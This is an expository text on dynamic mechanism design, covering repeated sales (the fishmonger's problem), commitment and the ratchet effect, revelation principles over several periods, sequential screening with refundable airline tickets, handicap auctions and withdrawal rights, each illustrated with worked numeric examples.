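The seller uses the tables to find the policy with the highest average total value per round, and sets one price per round for each bidder. The price is the amount by which the bidder's presence lowers the average total value for everyone else, including the seller, so it covers any harm an allocation does to the others by changing the market in later rounds. This applies the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (VCG) mechanism, which generalizes the second-price auction, to long-run averages.

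Suppose a seller has one item per round, and the market is busy half the time, whatever the seller does. Ana values the item at 0.8 when the market is busy and 0.2 when it is quiet, and Ben always values it at 0.4. The seller gives it to Ana in busy rounds and to Ben in quiet ones. Without Ana, Ben would get an average value of 0.4 per round instead of 0.2, so she pays 0.2 per round. Without Ben, Ana would get 0.5 instead of 0.4, so he pays 0.1. After paying, Ana gains 0.2 per round on average and Ben gains 0.1.

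Ana's average gain equals everyone's total value, counted with her real values, minus the total the others could reach without her. She can't change the second number, so she wants the seller to maximize the real total, and an honest table lets the seller do that. Leon and Etesami prove that honesty is best whatever the others submit and that honest bidders don't lose on average.

The seller has to know how the market moves between states, and the bidders have to know their full tables of values in advance. Leon and Etesami also consider a seller who must learn how the market works and bidders who learn their values as they go, but in that setting the bidders report after every round and honesty is only approximately best in the long run.

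Even with known tables, the guarantee against losses covers only the long-run average. If the market is quiet in the first round, Ana pays 0.2 and gets nothing. A bidder who refused to be behind at any time would not accept these terms.

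## Selling repeatedly to a buyer whose value never changes

If a seller who meets the same customer every day commits to a pricing rule in advance, and the two are equally patient, no rule earns more than a fixed price. This is true even though the seller learns something from each purchase and refusal and could adjust the price in response. The proof reduces the whole relationship to a single opening bid for a single item.

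Devanur, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales*, call this setting the fishmonger's problem. A customer wants one fresh fish on each of *T* days and values every fish at the same amount, *v*. The fishmonger knows only the distribution of *v*, and each morning's price can depend on what the customer did before. For now, the fishmonger announces the whole pricing rule on the first day and keeps to it. The customer cares only about their total gain over the *T* days.

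Suppose there are two days and values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The fishmonger charges a customer 0.6 on Monday, then 0.6 again on Tuesday if the customer bought and 0.3 if not. If customers looked only at each day's price, those with values above 0.6 would buy twice and those between 0.3 and 0.6 would buy only on Tuesday. Average revenue would be 0.57, compared with 0.5 from a fixed price of 0.5.

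A customer who knows the rule can do better by refusing on Monday. Buying only on Tuesday gains *v* − 0.3 and buying on both days gains 2*v* − 1.2, so only customers with values above 0.9 buy on Monday, and revenue falls to 0.3.

### Turning many days into one

For any pricing rule, let *j*ₜ(*v*) be 1 if a customer with value *v* buys on day *t* under their best plan, and 0 if not. Let *p*ₜ(*v*) be the price they face that day. The averages over all the days are

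*Q*(*v*) = (*j*₁(*v*) + … + *j*_T(*v*)) / *T*,

*P*(*v*) = (*j*₁(*v*)*p*₁(*v*) + … + *j*_T(*v*)*p*_T(*v*)) / *T*.

The fishmonger now runs an auction for one fish on one day. The customer reports a value *b*, gets the fish with probability *Q*(*b*) and pays *P*(*b*) on average.

A customer with value *v* who reports *b* expects to gain *v*·*Q*(*b*) − *P*(*b*), which is 1/*T* of what they would have gained over the *T* days by following the plan of a customer with value *b*. Their own plan would have gained them at least as much, so reporting honestly is a best choice. They could also have refused every fish, so an honest customer never expects to lose. The one-day auction is therefore truthful and acceptable to everyone, and it earns 1/*T* of what the pricing rule earned. No pricing rule can earn more than *T* times the best one-day revenue, because its one-day version would then beat the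 best one-day auction.

In the example, the conversion gives the following.

| Value | Fish bought in two days | Total paid | Chance of a fish in the auction | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 1/2 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 and above | 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.6 |

The auction earns 0.15, half of the 0.3 that the two-day rule earned.

Myerson's 1981 paper implies that the best one-day auction for a single buyer is a posted price, even if the seller may use lotteries. Tossing a coin between prices of 0.3 and 0.9 would give each customer the same chance of a fish and the same average payment as in the table. The price of 0.3 earns 0.21 on average and the price of 0.9 earns 0.09, so the coin toss earns 0.15. In any truthful one-day auction, the chance of a fish never falls as the buyer's value rises, so the auction earns at most what some random posted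 price earns. That revenue is an average over fixed prices, so the best fixed price earns at least as much.

With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best one-day price is 1/2, which earns 1/4 on average. No pricing rule earns more than *T*/4 on average over *T* days, and charging 1/2 every day earns exactly that. The fishmonger learns on the first day whether *v* is above 1/2, but cannot use this without changing how customers behave that day. The advertising designer who learned from clicks was in a better position, because advertisers could not hide the clicks.

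Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, call this result the *no-learning theorem*. Their proof uses a slightly different auction, which picks one of the *T* days at random and carries out that day's trade. The averages are the same, but the customer may pay more than *v* on the chosen day. To avoid this, the fishmonger can charge the average price per fish, *P*(*b*)/*Q*(*b*), whenever the customer gets the fish, and nothing otherwise. For an honest customer, this price never exceeds *v*.

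Devanur and colleagues credit the idea to Baron and Besanko (1984), whose *Regulation and Information in a Continuing Relationship* studies a regulator who commits to a pricing policy for a firm with private information about its costs. The costs may change over time, but when they stay the same, the problem reduces to a single-period one. Laffont and Tirole (1988) also note that if a firm's private information is fixed from the start and the regulator can commit, the best mechanism is the best static one.

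Devanur and colleagues extend the argument to several agents and to any objective that adds up over the days, such as welfare. It also holds if the relationship may end at random or everyone discounts the future at a common rate. The designer then picks each day with probability proportional to its weight. If both sides give Tuesday half the weight of Monday, the one-day auction uses Monday's trade with probability 2/3 and Tuesday's with probability 1/3.

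### When one side is more patient

When the fishmonger and the customer are equally patient, the constant price is not the only optimal rule. Vanunts and Drutsa (2018), in *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions*, describe a "big deal" that earns the same revenue, in which the customer pays for all the fish on the first day or gets none. Suppose there are two days and customers' values are evenly spread between 0 and 1. The fishmonger charges 1 on Monday and gives Monday's buyers their Tuesday fish for free. Customers with values above 1/2 accept, so expected revenue is 0.5.

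The two rules stop being equivalent if the fishmonger is less patient than the customer. Suppose the fishmonger values Tuesday's money at half as much as Monday's, while the customer counts both days fully. A constant price of 1/2 is now worth 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375 to the fishmonger, but the big deal is still worth 0.5 because all the money arrives on Monday. Vanunts and Drutsa prove that the big deal is optimal whenever the seller is the less patient side. The proof of the no-learning theorem fails here because the customer's gains and the seller's revenue weight the days differently, so no single random choice of day reproduces both.

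An impatient customer also lets the seller earn more, since waiting for a lower price is worth less to them. Suppose the customer counts Tuesday's gains at half and the fishmonger counts both days fully. The fishmonger charges 0.48 on Monday, then 0.57 after a purchase or 0.39 after a refusal. Customers with values above 0.57 buy on both days, and those between 0.39 and 0.57 buy only on Tuesday. Average revenue is 0.43 × 1.05 + 0.18 × 0.39, or about 0.52, which is more than under the constant price.

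Vanunts and Drutsa show that finding the best pricing rule in this case means choosing many prices at once, and that there is generally no formula for them. They solve examples numerically, and in some of these the best rule later raises the price above one the buyer has already refused.

### A seller who can't promise tomorrow's price

The no-learning theorem gives the most a fishmonger can earn, but earning that much requires commitment. Suppose there are two days, and the fish is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3 to the customer. A fishmonger who commits to a price of 3 sells to half the customers on both days, earning an average of 3 per customer over the two days. Committing to a price of 1 would earn 2.

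Now suppose the fishmonger chooses Tuesday's price on Tuesday. A price of 3 then earns more on average than a price of 1 if the chance that the customer's value is 3 exceeds 1/3. Suppose Monday's price is 2 and every customer with a value of 3 buys. The fishmonger would then charge 3 on Tuesday after a purchase and 1 after a refusal. A customer with a value of 3 would gain 1 in total by buying on Monday and 2 by waiting, so these customers don't all buy on Monday. The same is true at any Monday price above 1.

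Some customers with a value of 3 may still buy at a Monday price of 3, since they gain nothing either way if Tuesday's price is also 3. At most half of them can do so, because if more did, the fishmonger would lower Tuesday's price for customers who refused, and they would all wait. If exactly half buy, revenue is 0.75 on Monday and 1.5 on Tuesday, or 2.25 in total. The fishmonger does better by charging 1 on Monday, when everybody buys, and 3 on Tuesday, when half do. This earns 2.5, the most possible with posted prices, but 0.5 less than the fishmonger could earn by committing to prices in advance.

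Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. A manager has a reason to hold back if beating this year's production target means a higher target next year.

The loss from lacking commitment grows with the number of days. Devanur and colleagues solve the two-day case for values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The fishmonger charges 0.3 on Monday, and customers with values above 0.6 buy. Tuesday's price is 0.6 after a purchase and 0.3 after a refusal, so a customer with a value of exactly 0.6 gains 0.3 either way. Revenue is 0.45, compared with 0.5 under commitment. Over *n* days, a seller with commitment earns *n*/4, while a seller without it earns an amount that doesn't grow with *n*. Customers refuse all but very low prices until the last few days, because accepting a higher price would make every later fish more expensive.

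A seller can recover some of the loss with a partial promise, as in the many phone and internet contracts that guarantee the price won't go up but leave the company free to lower it. Devanur and colleagues show that a seller who can promise never to raise the price after a purchase earns roughly the square root of *n*/2 in the evenly spread case. Over 100 days this is about 7, compared with 25 under full commitment.

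In *Commitment and Fairness in a Continuing Regulatory Relationship*, Baron and Besanko (1987) consider a different compromise, in which the firm agrees not to quit as long as the regulator lets it earn a non-negative profit given the costs it has revealed. In one of their examples, both sides prefer this to a policy that is feasible without any commitment.

### A revelation principle for short-term promises

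A customer takes a risk by reporting honestly on Monday if the fishmonger can use the report against them on Tuesday. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2022) adapts the revelation principle to this problem by separating what the agent reports from what the designer sees.

In their model, the designer offers a new mechanism in each period and can commit only to the current one. The agent sends the mechanism a message that the designer never sees. The mechanism then produces an allocation and a public message, possibly at random, and the designer sees only these two outputs. In choosing a mechanism, the designer therefore also chooses how much to learn.

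Doval and Skreta prove that the designer can restrict attention to machines they call *canonical*. In a canonical machine, the agent reports its type, and the machine publicly displays a belief, meaning a probability for each type the agent might have. The allocation depends on the report only through this belief. Any equilibrium outcome of a game in which the designer picks short-term mechanisms is also the outcome of an equilibrium with canonical machines. In that equilibrium, the agent takes part and reports honestly, and the displayed belief is the one the designer should hold by the rules of probability.

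The fishmonger's price of 3 on Monday shows how this works. Half the customers with a value of 3 bought and half refused, so honesty about one's value would have spoiled the arrangement. A machine can toss the coin for them:

- If the report is 3, then half the time the machine sells the fish for 3 and displays "certainly 3". Otherwise it sells nothing and displays "3 with probability 1/3".
- If the report is 1, the machine always sells nothing and displays "3 with probability 1/3".

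The second display is accurate, because a quarter of all customers see it and have a value of 3, and half see it and have a value of 1. On Tuesday the fishmonger is willing to charge 3 after either display. Customers with a value of 3 gain nothing no matter what they report, and a customer with a value of 1 who lied could end up paying 3. Reporting honestly is therefore a best choice, and revenue is 2.25 as before.

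Doval and Skreta's proof first builds the agent's strategy into the machine, as in the ordinary revelation principle. Having several periods complicates this step, because the agent's behaviour today might depend on messages it typed in earlier, which the designer has never seen. These old messages don't affect anybody's payoff, so an agent who acts differently because of them must be indifferent between the two ways of acting. Doval and Skreta construct an equilibrium with the same outcomes in which the agent ignores the old messages.

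The second step replaces public messages with beliefs. In the original mechanism, two messages could lead to the same belief but different allocations, or different behaviour in the next period. Canonical mechanisms reproduce the different allocations by randomizing the allocation. To reproduce the different behaviour, the seller and the buyer observe a public random draw at the start of each period and use it to decide how to continue.

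This result again reduces the designer's problem to satisfying constraints. The agent must be willing to take part and report honestly, the displayed beliefs must be consistent with the designer's prior beliefs, and the designer must want to carry out the plan when each later period arrives.

Skreta showed that posted prices are best for a seller who has one durable item and two periods to sell it in, if the seller always sees the buyer's message. Doval and Skreta later showed that a seller with canonical machines can do strictly better by combining posted prices with a form of rationing.

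### A leader who can only act

The no-learning theorem also depends on what the designer controls. In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader commits to an action, possibly a random one, and a follower sees the commitment and responds. For example, a seller sets a price and a buyer responds. Albert and colleagues study repeated Stackelberg games in which the follower's type never changes and the leader commits to a policy that can depend on the follower's past actions.

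One of their examples can be read as a game between a ranger and a poacher. Each day, both choose the north or the south of a park, and the ranger gets 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if not. The poacher can hunt successfully only on a preferred side, which is equally likely to be north or south. On that side, the poacher gets 1 if the ranger is absent and 0.5 if the ranger is present. On the other side, the poacher gets 0.

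A ranger who follows the same plan every day meets the poacher half the time on average. Asking the poacher which side they prefer doesn't help, because a poacher who prefers the north would answer "south".

Suppose the ranger instead goes north on the first day and afterwards goes wherever the poacher was the day before. A northern poacher who spends a day in the south gives up 0.5 that day and gains at most 0.5 when the ranger leaves the north. Staying in the north is therefore a best choice, and a southern poacher has no reason to leave the south either. The ranger meets a northern poacher every day and a southern one every day but the first, for an average of *T* − 1/2 over *T* days. A static plan earns *T*/2, with or without reports. (In the version that Albert and colleagues give, the ranger moves south for good after one sighting there. With three or more days, a northern poacher could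 beat that rule by spending a single day in the south.)

The reduction to a single bid still holds here. Albert and colleagues compare a changing policy with a static policy that allows reports, and point out that a menu of changing policies would be stronger than either. With such a menu, the ranger could ask for a report at the start and still follow the poacher afterwards.

Turning many days into one fails because the ranger controls only the ranger's own position. The poacher loses nothing by lying in a one-day game, but does lose by lying when the game is repeated. The conversion would work if the ranger could make the poacher go to the side named in the report, because a northern poacher who answered "south" would have to hunt there and would get nothing. The fishmonger doesn't have this problem, because a customer who reports a low value gets fewer fish.

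Albert and colleagues argue that pricing is the exception among these games. When they draw the followers' payoffs at random, the chance that their condition for useful learning fails shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of follower types. In simulations, the condition held in 33 to 40% of games with two types and five possible follower actions, and in 98 or 99% of games with five types and fifteen actions. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so learning may also help in games that don't meet it. Payoffs in real conflicts are not random, so the result doesn't show how often learning would help in practice.

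A seller can still gain from watching past purchases if the best price is unavailable. In another of their examples, the buyer's value is 8, 35 or 96 with equal chance, and the seller can charge only 22, 40 or 61, or choose among these at random before the buyer decides. The best static policy randomizes so that the average price is 35, and earns 23⅓ a day. Over two days, the seller does better by charging 61 first, then keeping that price after a purchase or dropping to an average of 35 after a refusal. A buyer with a value of 96 buys twice, because that gains 70 and waiting gains only 61. Revenue averages 26⅙ a day. This is still less than the 32 a day that a fixed price of 96 would earn, so the upper limit from the no-learning theorem holds, though no constant price available to the seller reaches it.

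### Buyers the seller can't tell apart

A single opening bid is useful only if the seller remembers who made it. *The Simplicity of Optimal Dynamic Mechanisms* (Correa, Cristi and Vargas Koch, 2024) studies sellers who can't remember this. Buyers arrive over several periods, and each wants one unit of the same good and stays until they get it. A mechanism is *anonymous* if what happens in one period can't depend on what buyers did in earlier ones.

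Suppose Ana arrives in the first period and values the good at 1, and Ben arrives in the second and values it at 1/2. The seller knows this and has plenty of stock, but can't tell them apart. A seller who could recognize them would charge Ana 1 in either period and Ben 1/2, for a total of 3/2. With posted prices alone, the seller must charge 1/2 in the second period to sell to Ben. Ana can wait for that price, so the seller earns at most 1.

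The seller can do better by limiting the stock in the second period. The price is 3/4 in the first period and 1/2 in the second, when only one unit is for sale. If Ana buys immediately, she gains 1/4. If she waits, she competes with Ben for the single unit and has a 50% chance of gaining 1/2, so her expected gain is also 1/4. She therefore buys in the first period, Ben buys in the second, and revenue is 5/4.

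| Seller's method | Ana pays | Ben pays | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing each buyer | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Prices and rationing | 3/4 | 1/2 | 5/4 |
| Posted prices only | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

With only two buyers, even an anonymous seller can earn 3/2. The seller waits until both are present and asks for their values. If the answers are 1 and 1/2, each buyer pays the value they reported. Otherwise, neither buyer gets anything. If Ben is honest, Ana can't gain by claiming a value of 1/2, because her lie would change the pair of answers and she would get nothing.

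Both methods help less in large markets. Suppose we replace Ana and Ben with *M* small buyers each, and each small buyer wants 1/*M* of a unit. If one of Ana's replacements waits, the stock set aside for the second period is almost enough for everyone, and the waiting buyer gets a share with probability *M*/(*M* + 1). The seller can therefore charge only 1/2 + 1/(2(*M* + 1)) in the first period. With nine buyers in each group, total revenue is 1.05, and it approaches 1 as the groups grow. Correa and colleagues prove that with unlimited stock and infinitely many tiny buyers, posted prices that vary over time are the best anonymous mechanism.

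Rationing can still raise revenue in large markets when stock is limited. Suppose a seller has 3/2 units, and a unit mass of tiny buyers with value 1 arrives first, followed by a unit mass with value 2/3. Posted prices earn at most 1, either by selling one unit at 1 or all the stock at 2/3. The seller can instead offer one unit at 5/6 in the first period and half a unit at 2/3 in the second. An early buyer gains 1/6 by buying immediately, and waiting gives the same expected gain, a half chance of gaining 1/3. All the early buyers therefore buy in the first period, and revenue is 5/6 + 1/3 = 7/6. Correa and colleagues show that, in markets like this, the best anonymous mechanism can be built with at most one posted price and one cheaper lottery in each period.

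## Agents who learn something after the first bid

A single opening bid is enough when agents know at the start everything that will affect their later choices. Travellers who book a flight weeks ahead often don't know what the trip will be worth to them. An airline can earn more by asking them at booking and again just before departure than by taking a single bid at either time. Economists call this *sequential screening*.

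### Two kinds of traveller

*Sequential Screening* (Courty and Li, 2000) gives an example in which a seat costs the airline 1. One third of travellers are leisure travellers, whose values are spread evenly between 1 and 2. The rest are business travellers, whose values are spread evenly over two ranges, from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. Travellers know which type they are when they book, but they learn their exact value only just before departure.

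The airline could sell seats in advance at 1.5 without refunds. *Screening Frontiers* (2026) calls this a "nonrefundable posted price" and describes it as common even when buyers are unsure of their values. Both kinds of traveller expect the trip to be worth 1.5, so everyone buys. The airline could instead wait until travellers know their values, which are then spread evenly between 0 and 3 across the whole group. The best price is then 2.

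The third option is to offer two tickets at booking, one at 1.5 without a refund and one at 1.75 with a refund of 1.

| Airline's method | Profit per leisure traveller | Profit per business traveller | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell at 1.5 in advance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| Wait and charge 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| Offer both tickets at booking | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2/3 |

Leisure travellers always value the trip at 1 or more, so they would never use the refund and prefer the cheaper ticket. Business travellers fly half the time, when the trip is worth 2.5 on average, and otherwise take the refund. The refundable ticket is therefore worth 1.25 + 0.5 = 1.75 to them, which is its price. They gain nothing from either ticket and, by the usual convention, choose the one the airline prefers. The airline collects 1.75 from each of them and then spends 1 on either a seat or a refund.

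The airline can't earn this much from a single report. If it fixes everything at booking, it can collect at most 1.5 per seat and earn at most 1/2. Selling a chance of a seat doesn't help, because half a chance halves both the traveller's value and the airline's cost. If the airline asks for a report only at departure, its best option is to post a price of 2. With two tickets, travellers report once by choosing a ticket and again by deciding whether to take the refund, which reveals whether the trip is worth more than 1 to them. The airline then flies exactly those travellers who value the seat above its cost, and collects the whole surplus.

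The second report is necessary only because the airline can't see travellers' values at departure.

### What the refunds are for

The refund acts as a price for flying, since a traveller who flies gives it up. In a working-paper version, Courty and Li (1998) study two types of traveller in two cases. Business travellers either tend to value the flight more than the other type does, or value it the same on average but with more uncertainty. In both cases, the best refund for business travellers equals the cost of the seat, so they fly exactly when they value the flight above that cost.

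The airline may make the leisure ticket inefficient to stop business travellers from buying it. For example, suppose leisure values run from 0.9 to 2.1 instead of from 1 to 2. With no refund, a leisure traveller with a value of 0.95 flies even though the seat costs the airline 1. A refund of 1 would prevent this and let the airline earn about 0.504 per leisure traveller instead of 0.5. But leisure travellers would pay at most 1.504 for this refundable ticket. At that price, business travellers would buy it too, instead of paying 1.75. The airline would lose about 0.25 on each business traveller to gain 0.004 on each leisure traveller.

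Courty and Li call this a subsidy for leisure travel and find that it tends to be best when seats are cheap to provide. When seats are expensive, the airline may do better with the opposite distortion, a refund so large that some leisure travellers stay at home even though their trip is worth more than the seat costs.

### The revelation principle over several periods

Myerson extended the revelation principle to several periods in 1986. In each period, agents confidentially report whatever they have just learned, and the designer confidentially recommends an action to each. The designer can consider only mechanisms in which reporting honestly and following the recommendations is an equilibrium. *Revenue Equivalence, Profit Maximization, and Transparency in Dynamic Mechanisms* (Segal and Toikka, 2007) applies this principle to agents who only report. Each agent reports its current type in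 each period and learns about the designer's information only through the decisions it can observe.

As in the one-message proof, the designer plays the agent's old strategy on its behalf, but now does so day by day, using all the reports so far. Because the designer handles the old messages, the agent sees no more than it did in the old mechanism and has no new way to time its lies.

Honesty has to be a best choice only for an agent who has been honest so far. Suppose a renter's value for the van is 2 or 5 on Monday, and on Tuesday it either stays the same or rises by 1. A renter with a value of 5 who reports 2 on Monday will have a value of 5 or 6 on Tuesday, when the owner expects a report of 2 or 3. Neither report would be honest, so the principle can't require honesty at this point. It does require that the renter not gain from the first lie, even by following it with the best possible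 second lie.

These combined lies make multi-period mechanisms harder to check than single-bid ones. The travellers are an easy case because, once they have a ticket, whether to ask for the refund depends only on the refund and their actual value. Even a traveller who lied at booking therefore has no reason to lie again. Bergemann and Välimäki (2017) point out in *Dynamic Mechanism Design* that this is true of sequential screening in general.

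### Which equilibria support it

The one-message proof uses *Nash equilibrium*, which doesn't restrict what agents would do in situations their plans never lead to, so such an equilibrium can rest on threats that nobody would carry out. *Sequential equilibrium* rules out these threats by requiring agents to act sensibly even after a surprise, with beliefs they could have reached if everyone made very rare mistakes.

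Forges showed in 1986 that the revelation principle holds over several periods for Nash equilibrium. *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) shows that it can fail for sequential equilibrium when several agents have both private information and actions to take.

In the example, Ana picks A, B or C, and then privately sees a signal that is *n* or *p* with equal chance. A mediator picks A or B. Ana gains 1 if her pick differs from the mediator's, but she loses 3 if she picks C, so she would never choose it on purpose. Ben and the mediator then learn whether the picks differed, and Ben can punish Ana. If he does, Ana loses 1. Ben also loses 1, unless Ana chose C and saw *p*.

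The mediator wants to tell Ana to pick A or B at random, have her obey, and then pick the same letter. Ana will obey only if Ben would punish her when her pick differs from the mediator's. Ben will punish her only if he is certain that she chose C by mistake and saw *p*, which he can learn only through her report to the mediator. But if Ana had chosen C, she would report whatever made punishment least likely. So when the mediator tells Ben to punish her, Ben thinks *p* has a probability of at most one half, and he refuses.

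An extra message solves the problem. The mediator can give Ana a "free pass", a promise to almost certainly ignore her report, so that she has no reason to lie. If the mediator tells Ben to punish, Ben can believe that Ana had a free pass, chose C by mistake and honestly reported *p*, and that the mediator then broke the promise by mistake. The free pass has to be possible, but in equilibrium the mediator never gives it. The spare message in Whitmeyer's example of unwanted equilibria also has its effect without anybody sending it.

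Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the principle holds for sequential equilibrium if there is only one agent, or if agents have private information but take no hidden actions. These cases include auctions, rentals and ticket sales in which agents only report or choose from a menu. The principle also holds in general for a more permissive concept, *conditional probability perfect Bayesian equilibrium*. Even where it fails for sequential equilibrium, a designer can find all the achievable outcomes by looking at direct mechanisms for Nash equilibria in which nobody ever takes an action that no reasonable belief could justify. Carrying out these outcomes may need extra messages, however. These results are for games with finitely many types, actions and periods, while much of the work on dynamic mechanisms assumes continuous types.

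*A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* (Tian, 2026) extends the revelation principle to agents whose hidden actions affect what they later learn. Under certain conditions on how actions produce information, any equilibrium outcome can be achieved by a mechanism in which agents honestly report their whole private histories. Reporting only the current type may not be equivalent. If a contractor secretly surveyed a site on Monday, the contractor's estimate on Tuesday means something different from an estimate made without a survey. The designer must also deter combinations of false reports and hidden actions, such as claiming that a job is difficult and then putting in little effort.

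### How much the later reports cost

A seller has to leave buyers some of the gains from trade to get them to report honestly what they know when they sign, but may not have to leave them any more to get honest reports of what they learn afterwards.

Suppose a seller has a second-hand piano that is worth nothing to her. A buyer starts with an estimate *e* of its value, and playing it reveals a further amount *s*, so the piano is worth *e* + *s* to the buyer. The amounts *e* and *s* are independent, and each is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The seller can let the buyer play the piano but can't observe *e* or *s*.

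| Seller's method | Average revenue |
|---|---|
| Sell before the trial at 0.75 | 0.563 |
| Sell after the trial at 0.82 | 0.544 |
| Sell options before the trial | 0.583 |
| Observe *s* and charge (1 + *s*)/2 | 0.583 |

In the third row, the buyer pays a fee before the trial for the right to buy the piano afterwards at a price *K*. The buyer can choose any *K* from 0.5 to 1, and the fee is (1 − *K*)². A buyer with an estimate of 0.4 does best with *K* = 0.6, pays a fee of 0.16, and buys if the surprise is at least 0.2. Buyers with an estimate *e* of up to 0.5 choose *K* = 1 − *e*, and those with higher estimates choose *K* = 0.5.

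The seller in the last row sees the surprise and needs to know only *e*. By Myerson's formula, a sale to a buyer with estimate *e* is worth *e* + *s* − (1 − *e*) to this seller. The seller should therefore sell when *e* is at least (1 − *s*)/2, which a price of (1 + *s*)/2 achieves. The options lead to the same sales, and the seller who can't see the surprise earns just as much.

The options work because at signing the buyer knows no more about *s* than the seller does, so the seller can include the average benefit of a good surprise in the fee. The buyer keeps some of the surplus only because the seller can't see the buyer's estimate at that point.

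Eső and Szentes (2007), in *Optimal Information Disclosure in Auctions and the Handicap Auction*, prove that a seller who can release extra information without seeing it does best by releasing all of it, and earns as much as if the seller could observe it. In the example, holding the trial adds about 0.02 to the best revenue possible without it.

What a buyer learns later generally depends on the first estimate. Eső and Szentes therefore measure the new information as a percentile, which is the final value's rank among the final values of buyers with the same first estimate. This percentile is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the estimate was, so it contains only the new part. Bergemann and Välimäki add that the seller loses nothing by not seeing the new part if the best rule for a seller who does see it sells more readily to buyers for whom it is higher.

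### The handicap auction

When there are several buyers, Eső and Szentes replace the options with a *handicap auction*. Before the trial, each buyer picks a price premium from a menu where smaller premiums cost more. After the trial, the buyers bid in a second-price auction, and the winner pays the second-highest bid plus their own premium.

Suppose Ana and Ben both want the piano. A buyer with estimate *e* now picks a premium of 1 − *e*. After the trial, the buyer bids the value of the piano minus the premium.

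| Buyer | Estimate | Surprise | Value | Premium | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Ana wins even though Ben values the piano more. She pays 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, plus her fee for the premium. An extra 0.1 in the estimate raises a bid by 0.2, while an extra 0.1 in the surprise raises it by only 0.1. This favors buyers with high estimates and gives them a reason to reveal those estimates at the start.

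Li and Shi (2017) found that a seller who can let buyers learn different amounts depending on their first report often earns more by releasing some of the information than by releasing all of it. Guo, Li and Shi (2025), in *Optimal Discriminatory Disclosure*, study sellers who offer a menu that varies both the price and what the buyer may find out.

### Why the first report matters less over time

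Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014) extend these ideas to many periods, with a decision in each. They measure how much a small change in the agent's first type would change its type in a later period, holding all later surprises fixed, and call this the *impulse response*. The seller distorts each period's decision in proportion to the impulse response.

Suppose a renter's value for the van is spread evenly between 0 and 1 on day 0. Each day after that, the value is half of the previous day's value plus a new random amount between 0 and 0.5. Raising the first value by 0.1 raises the next day's value by 0.05 and the value after that by 0.025. An owner with no costs does best by renting out the van on day *t* if that day's value is at least (1 − *v*₀)/2ᵗ, where *v*₀ is the first value.

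| First value | Lowest value that rents on day 0 | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The owner can do this by offering subscriptions, each with an entry fee and a list of falling daily prices. The table shows these prices. A renter who reports a higher first value pays a larger fee and gets lower prices. By day 3, renters take the van almost whenever it is worth anything to them. The owner gains from this because the entry fee collects most of the expected benefit in advance.

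If the value never changes, the impulse response is always 1, so the threshold on every day is 1 − *v*₀. Renters with values of at least 0.5 rent every day and the others never rent, just as under the fishmonger's constant price. If each day's value is independent of the earlier ones, the impulse response is 0 from day 1 onwards, so the owner distorts only the first day's decision and collects the entire expected value of the later days in the fee.

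Segal and Toikka's 2007 paper, a forerunner of this work, shows that when types follow a process like the renter's, the decision on any day depends only on the first report and that day's report. The paper also proves a multi-period version of revenue equivalence. If two mechanisms lead to the same decisions and give the lowest first type the same expected gain, they earn the designer the same on average, regardless of how they schedule payments or what information they disclose to the agents along the way.

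The formulas rule out only small lies, so the designer still has to check larger ones. With a single report, it was enough to check that higher types never got less. Bergemann and Välimäki explain that no equally simple test exists over several periods. If the agent's types don't depend on what it gets, a sufficient condition is that reporting a higher value in any period never lowers what the agent gets in that period or later. The van subscription meets this condition.

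### When customers can change their minds

The airline's two tickets and the seller's options both leave some customers worse off than if they had not taken part. A leisure traveller who ends up with a value of 1.2 has paid 1.5, and a business traveller who takes the refund has lost 0.75. If customers can withdraw at no cost once they know their values, the airline can't use such contracts. Withdrawal rights restrict contracts much as a renter's refusal ever to be behind does, except that only the customer's final position matters.

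Krähmer and Strausz studied this case in a 2015 paper on withdrawal rights, motivated by European consumer rules on distance selling. They found that, under a regularity condition on how the types' value distributions compare, the seller does best by asking for no report at booking and posting a price that customers accept or refuse once they know their values.

This result does not cover the travellers in the example. Suppose the airline offers two tickets at booking and charges nothing for either until departure. One gives the right to buy a seat at 2. The other is a standby ticket, which gives a 50% chance of being able to buy a seat at 1.5.

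- Business travellers gain 0.5 on average from the first ticket when their value is between 2 and 3. With the standby ticket, they would gain 1 on average but only half the time, so they are indifferent.
- Leisure travellers never value the trip above 2, so they choose standby. Half of them want a seat at 1.5 and half of those get one.

The airline earns 1/3 from business travellers, as before, and another 1/24 from leisure travellers, for a total of 3/8. Nobody ever regrets booking. It matters that travellers choose at booking, because a business traveller who already knew their value was 2.2 would prefer standby.

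In a later paper on the scope of sequential screening, Bergemann, Castro and Weintraub worked out exactly when a report at booking helps if buyers have withdrawal rights. When it helps and there are two types, the seller gives the low type a random allocation, as with the standby ticket, and the high type a deterministic one.

Whether standby tickets help can depend on the mix of customers. Suppose seats cost the airline nothing, leisure values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and business values between 0 and 2. If business travellers make up at most half of the market, a single price is best. If they make up two thirds, the best single price is 0.75, which earns 0.375. The airline can then earn slightly more, 0.381, by offering a certain seat at 0.86 alongside a 73% chance of a seat at 0.67. Standby tickets bring in less from leisure travellers, so they are worthwhile only if there are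 enough business travellers to pay the higher price.

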